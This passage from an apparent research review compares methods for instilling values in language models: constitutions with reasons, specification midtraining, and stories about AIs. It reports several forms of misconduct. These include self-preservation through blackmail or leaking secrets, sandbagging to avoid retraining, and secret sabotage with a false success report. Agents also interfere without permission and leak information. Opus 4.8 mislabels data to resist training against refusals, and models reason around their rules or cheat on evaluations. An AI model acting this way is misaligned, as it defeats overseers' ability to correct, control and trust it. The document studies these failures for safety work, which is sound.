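The nearest published test of training on reasons found little effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b separately on three constitutions with the same five rules, on harm, honesty, cheating on evaluations, a preference for certain cheeses and support for America. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the first four rules from American interests. The three models scored similarly on tests of misalignment and honesty.

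The training also didn't reproduce Anthropic's gain on agentic misalignment. The model given values took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the models given bare or assigned rules did so somewhat more often. That might be because the usual blackmail scenario gives the agent the goal of serving American interests, and all three constitutions could have reinforced that goal.

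The experiment also differed from Anthropic's work in changing the reasons in the constitution rather than those in the example responses. "Avoid harm, because America's lead in AI depends on trust" is a thin reason because it leaves out the person who would be harmed. In work on model spec midtraining, explaining the values behind rules did help, so the quality of the explanation may matter.

When Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the trained models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, the models soon complied almost as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, the trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reward training. Learning to consult their principles had also given the models practice at arguing their way round them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled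 Under Pressure*, found a different weakness in two open models. Deliberation made them more likely to follow a written rule, even when doing so would harm someone who was not present.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* offers a partial parallel in the opposite case, training models to comply with every request. The researchers wanted such models for safety research but did not want them to become malicious in general. Training only on examples of compliance left the models somewhat misaligned, and they often expressed regret about their answers. Adding questions and answers about a constitution that explained the intended character reduced both problems. Adding documents as well made the models more likely to underperform deliberately on a test when it appeared that a good score would lead to retraining.

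The best evidence from another company that chat training can carry over this broadly is *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), though the study does not isolate the effect of training on reasons. The team trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk. These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the rest was ordinary data. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

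The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After Jagadeesh and colleagues corrected for running so many tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Deceptive tool use fell, although the trait data didn't train for good behaviour with tools. In a separate run where the 5% contained only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 benchmarks unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code.

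The scoring guides mostly rewarded what an answer did, such as withdrawing a medical claim that the model couldn't verify, although some traits also required the model to explain its thinking. So realistic, varied situations and careful scoring may be enough to make what the model learns carry over broadly. OpenAI did not compare guides that reward explanations with guides that don't.

### How much the blackmail test still measures

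Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so pretraining text about the test can't explain the results of experiments on them. Such text could have affected the scores of later models.

Other companies' models now pass the blackmail test too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran it, along with a corporate espionage scenario, on four recent models from three developers. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action, with or without the paper's prompting method. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

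Some of the good behaviour also depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test, which may have taught it to recognise the situation as well as to behave well in it. Repeating the experiment on a model trained on the advice data would show whether training on that data avoids the problem.

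### Agent failures in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues also looked for failures outside the old scenarios. They wrote new simulated workplaces, ran each model 20 times in each one, and used GPT-5.5 to classify the results.

In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Its manager has heard the objection and decided to proceed. In the second, a founder closing a start-up wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, an agent discovers that its employer is about to publish a misleading safety result. The table shows how many of the 20 runs included each kind of misconduct.

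| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered without permission | Altered records to hide the payment | Leaked the safety result outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
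| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

In one run, Gemini replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a normal success. The Claude models never hid their interference, and apart from Opus 4.6 they rarely helped with the fraud. The table shows that these failures recur, but 20 runs each, in scenarios that the researchers had refined against particular models, aren't a sound basis for ranking the developers.

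The Claude models acted notably often on ethical grounds against the people they worked for. In an earlier version of the third scenario, Opus 4.5 tried the proper channels and found that its own emails to outsiders were blocked. It then gave a nervous junior employee evidence and wording for a post in a channel shared with researchers at other labs. It repeatedly told her that she didn't have to act.

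In the fourth study, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused either to help cause distress to AI subjects or to maintain a surveillance system, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that such labels would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. It did so in 3.3% of cases when told that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used as examples to avoid, which would strengthen refusals in future models. When allowed to decline to label, Opus 4.8 usually declined but still mislabelled 16.7%. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% under the original prompt, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly.

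These models had learned to weigh ethical considerations, and they did so in situations unlike the blackmail test, including some where, under Anthropic's constitution, the model should only object or decline. The study doesn't link this to the advice data, and the power-grid example, if anything, teaches deference to human decisions. Running the labelling experiment on two copies of one model, one trained with the advice data and one without, would show whether teaching ethical reasons also makes a model more willing to act on them without permission.

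## Teaching the policy from documents before fine-tuning

Examples of good behavior usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a model's training examples show agents calmly accepting that a company is about to replace them. The model might learn to respect decisions by the people in charge, or it might only learn to sound calm in emails about replacement. Both lessons produce the same answers in training, but only the first would stop an agent from secretly copying itself to another server.

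Developers can use midtraining, before the model sees any fine-tuning examples, to try to determine which lesson it will learn from them. Another model writes a large collection of documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text, and the model in training learns to predict them word by word. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents that discuss the developer's specification and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tuned the model on examples meant to illustrate what the documents had explained.

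### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues studied a toy version of the problem, in which the fine-tuning examples were chats where an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences might reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just opinions about cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

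The two copies then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

Documents could also change a model's values without affecting how it interprets the examples. A model that has read at length about a pro-American assistant may become more pro-American whatever comes next. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six open models, with and without the documents and with and without the cheese chats. If *T* is a model's score for a value, then

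interaction = (*T* with both − *T* with chats only) − (*T* with documents only − *T* with neither).

This is the effect of the documents when the cheese chats follow, minus their effect when the chats don't. It should be above zero if the documents shape what the model learns from the chats. For pro-American views in Llama it was 0.16, so the documents raised the score by 16 points more when the chats followed. For affordability in the same model it was −0.04, which can't be distinguished from zero.

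Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six showed a clearly positive interaction, one was borderline and five showed no clear effect. Baines and colleagues trained each version once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so some of the failures to find a clear effect may be due to noise. Documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but in these models they did so unreliably.

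### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on Anthropic's agentic misalignment test, using scenarios where an agent could avoid being replaced by leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

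The fine-tuning examples were single-turn, tool-free conversations that followed this specification. The table shows how often two Qwen models took a harmful action as agents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is modelled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows in OpenAI's method, so it doesn't show how well the full method would do.

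The main result has held up. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and found that the fully trained versions misbehaved in 3.3% and 10.7% of runs. Versions they trained themselves misbehaved in 6% and 10.9%.

The documents also reduced the need to train on written reasoning. Models trained on the documents and then on examples without reasoning behaved better than models trained only on examples with reasoning. That would suit developers who leave the chain of thought untrained so they can monitor it.

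The advantage of training on the documents first shrank as the number of examples grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same misconduct rate. Qwen3 needed about one-tenth as many when the examples included reasoning. But with the most examples, Qwen3's misconduct rate was close to zero with or without the documents. The test may have become too easy to distinguish the methods. It is also possible that documents mostly replace examples, in which case a developer who has plenty of good examples would gain little from the documents.

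In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) followed the same general approach with a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They report that the chat fine-tuning effectively instilled the intended traits, including in situations unlike the training data.

### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Anthropic expects models to generalise better from explained rules than from rules given without explanation. The opposite view is also reasonable, since values can be vague and a longer list of rules covers more cases. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the models trained on each of the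 three specifications saw the same amount of text.

Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how often they led to policy misuse, the researchers' term for reasoning in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
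| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked much better than subrules on Qwen2.5. The difference was small on Qwen3 because there was little misuse to begin with. Explanations plausibly work better because a rule given without its purpose lets a model supply one that suits what it was already going to do.

Khursheed and colleagues tested a harder case, in which they rewarded models for breaking the rule against harm. The model that had learned reasons for its rules then argued its way round that rule about as often as the others. When asked about buying things with stolen card details, one model that hadn't learned reasons decided that its rule permitted an answer because nobody would be physically hurt. Explanations may therefore make a model less likely to invent excuses by itself without protecting it from training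 that rewards excuses. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

### OpenAI's test with stories

OpenAI got much less from training on articles and stories about AIs from *Alignment Pretraining*. It trained one copy of the model on documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. It then gave all three copies reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar questions.

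The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less. On multiple-choice questions about fictional scenarios like those in the documents, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions based on an AI safety textbook. Those two copies scored about the same on most chat tests, but the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term wellbeing. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

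These documents were stories about how AIs behave, not a policy for the model to follow. OpenAI lists knowledge of the model's own specification among the kinds of data it had not tried. The later training also contained no safety examples for the documents to help the model interpret. Li and colleagues found that documents alone worked far less well than documents combined with examples, so a weak effect in OpenAI's experiment is unsurprising.

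The lack of safety examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the documents and stories that Kutasov and colleagues used reduced blackmail when followed by training on general chats alone. Their later reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement, but it rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

### Rules a model has read but never practised

A developer might hope to write every rule into the documents, demonstrate some of them in fine-tuning and have the model follow the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world, so the models could not have learned its rules in pretraining. In this world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews, and a charter determines which crew should get each voyage. Three of the charter's rules set qualifications, such as having enough skill, and four rank the crews that qualify, first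 by which has made the fewest voyages that year. The charter never mentions price.

The researchers trained models on documents about all seven rules, then fine-tuned them on voyages where the clerk follows the charter at extra cost. Only five of the rules affected the right answer in those examples. Of the other two, one limits how many voyages a crew can make in a week, and the other breaks certain ties in favor of crews that have deferred more often that quarter.

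Models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not they had read the documents, so the examples alone were enough to teach those rules. On voyages decided by the two undemonstrated rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. If demonstrating those two rules would have raised compliance to 100%, the documents produced 42% of that improvement in GLM and 15% in Gemma. The training did carry over to undemonstrated rules, but not reliably enough for a developer to depend on it for an important rule.

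Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations, because about half the documents worked through a particular case. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked cases for every rule and fine-tuned the model on voyages where the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice later conflicted with the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% after reading documents with worked cases and 22% after reading unrelated text. Descriptions alone provided about a third of the benefit. This is a serious limitation for safety because people can't write worked cases for situations they haven't foreseen.

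Fine-tuning a model on some rules can also make it follow others less often. The researchers invented a programming language, Python 4, with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Their fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules and left out four others that the documents had covered. GLM used the four omitted rules in 74.6% of relevant tests before this fine-tuning and 49.6% afterwards. Gemma 4 12B fell from 47.7% to 9.2%. Perhaps the examples trained the models to treat Python 4 as ordinary Python with only the four demonstrated changes.

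The models meanwhile got better at solving problems that seemed to require the missing rules. Nearly all of these solutions avoided the rules, for example by multiplying matrices with loops instead of the language's new operator. A developer who measured only whether the programs worked would have concluded that the rules had carried over. Developers could make the same mistake with a safety test that records a good outcome without checking how the model reached it.

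### When a few examples point the other way

To study motives, Baines and colleagues trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 voyages where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples fitted either motive. In some versions, they replaced 164 examples (2%) with voyages where the two motives conflicted and the clerk followed one of them. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter when tested on new conflicts.

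| Documents | Examples fit both motives | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| Clerks who maximise profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

When the examples were consistent with more than one motive, the documents almost completely determined which one the model learned. But 164 examples favouring the cheapest crew reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90% to 13%. Increasing the midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion raised that figure only to 17%. The affected model had also become sensitive to price, following the charter less often as the extra cost rose.

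Baines and colleagues overstate one half of their result when they conclude that a small number of conflicting examples reverses the preference in either direction. After training on profit documents and 164 charter examples, the model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice, at 46% to 38%. With the same examples and unrelated documents, it followed the charter 77% of the time, so the profit documents kept much of their influence.

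The figure of 2% also makes the documents look weaker than they are. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 showed which motive the clerk should prefer, and they all showed the same one. A model could reasonably treat them as better evidence about its job than any number of articles about clerks.

Baines and colleagues ran a fairer test using the specification about self-preservation, in which 2% of the fine-tuning answers opposed the policy and the rest supported it. Misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it was 65%, so they still prevented about half of the misconduct. When 20% of the answers opposed the policy, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as one without that training. For Qwen3, this happened only at 80%. A few bad examples among thousands of good ones can therefore do considerable harm, and a developer is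 likely to have some because nobody checks every example in a large training set.

Rewards can have the same effect as examples. When Khursheed and colleagues put their constitution-trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating, the models learned to cheat. Adding conversations that rewarded answers consistent with the rule against cheating made no difference on the coding tasks. But the constitution training still had an effect on written tasks unlike the coding environments, where the models cheated about half as often as a model that had gone through the same environments without learning the constitution.

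### Quoting the charter and choosing the cheapest crew

A model can stop acting on a policy and still know it. The GLM model that had seen 164 opposing examples followed the charter in 13% of conflicts, compared with 90% for the unaffected model. Yet it knew the charter about as well and was about as likely to endorse following rules over making money, so one could not tell the two models apart by asking them questions in chat.

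Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap between knowledge and action. Baines and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B, which can reason before it answers, and rewarded correct assignments on voyages where the charter's choice was also the cheapest. After reinforcement learning, the model already trained on the charter documents followed the charter only about eight points more often than a model without that training when neither used written reasoning, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it.

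The model often used the charter in its reasoning to narrow the list of crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have read in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Asking the model in a separate conversation which crew the charter requires would help settle this.

### Why the studies disagree

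The studies asked models to extend their training in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

| | Specification documents | Stories about AIs | Charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A policy with reasons | AIs behaving well or badly | An invented policy, with worked cases in about half the documents |
| Later training | Conversations that follow the policy | Mathematics and code, without safety examples | Voyage assignments |
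| What was new in the test | Acting as an agent | The subject and, in some tests, the use of tools | Rules without examples, or conflicts between motives |

Li and colleagues changed the setting from chat to agent work, but their examples followed the same specification the agent needed. The charter experiment introduced new rules in the same setting. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so the 5% misconduct rate and the 53% compliance rate don't contradict each other.

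The kind of rule probably matters too. Someone who understands why an agent shouldn't cling to its existence can work out that it shouldn't leak secrets to avoid being replaced. But the rule that a tie goes to the crew with more deferrals doesn't follow from the rest of the charter, so the model has to remember it, as it does the double semicolons in Python 4. If this is the explanation, documents should help more with broad ethical principles than with conventions such as a company's limits on financial advice.

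Jose and Stastny suggest that it also matters whether documents give a model new associations or have to override ones it already holds. In their study, documents steered later learning predictably in the first case but had unpredictable effects in the second. This could help explain OpenAI's result, since a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about AIs before midtraining begins. It fits the other studies less well. The charter was entirely new to the models, yet 164 examples were enough to override it, while the specification about self-preservation overcame a tendency the Qwen models already had.

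Training details may explain some of the disagreement. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a special context, marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the token present. Without the token, it gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. The benefit did not appear reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Most of the charter results also come from a single training run, so differences between models of different sizes could be partly due to chance.

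### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would vary these features separately in one model. A researcher could write a specification with ten principles and leave two out of the fine-tuning examples. One should follow from the reasons given for the other principles, such as a rule that the model must not copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down. The other should be a convention, such as asking for approval before any payment above £500.

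The researcher would then train four copies of the model on different documents of equal length: unrelated text, stories about well-behaved AIs, the ten principles without reasons, or the ten principles with reasons. They would fine-tune each copy in three separate ways, on general chats alone, on chats that also demonstrate eight of the principles, and on chats that demonstrate all ten. None of the documents should include a worked case for the two principles missing from the eight-principle chats. The researcher would give all twelve models the same tests of those two principles, in chat and with tools, along with harmless tasks that look similar.

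If documents shape what a model learns from examples, training on documents that state the principles should help more when eight demonstrations follow than when none do. The interaction formula would measure this difference. If reasons matter, including them should improve performance on the principle that can be derived from them more than on the payment rule. If OpenAI's documents failed because they were stories, the copy trained on stories should do worse than the copies trained on documents that state the principles, even after the same examples. Comparison with the models trained on all ten principles would show how much of the gap remained.

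The researcher should then repeat the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples opposing the policy, and again with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code afterwards. Several runs at two or more model sizes would show whether the results are stable. If models followed the missing principles better only after seeing all ten demonstrated, documents would reduce the number of examples needed, but developers would still have to demonstrate every rule they need a model to follow.
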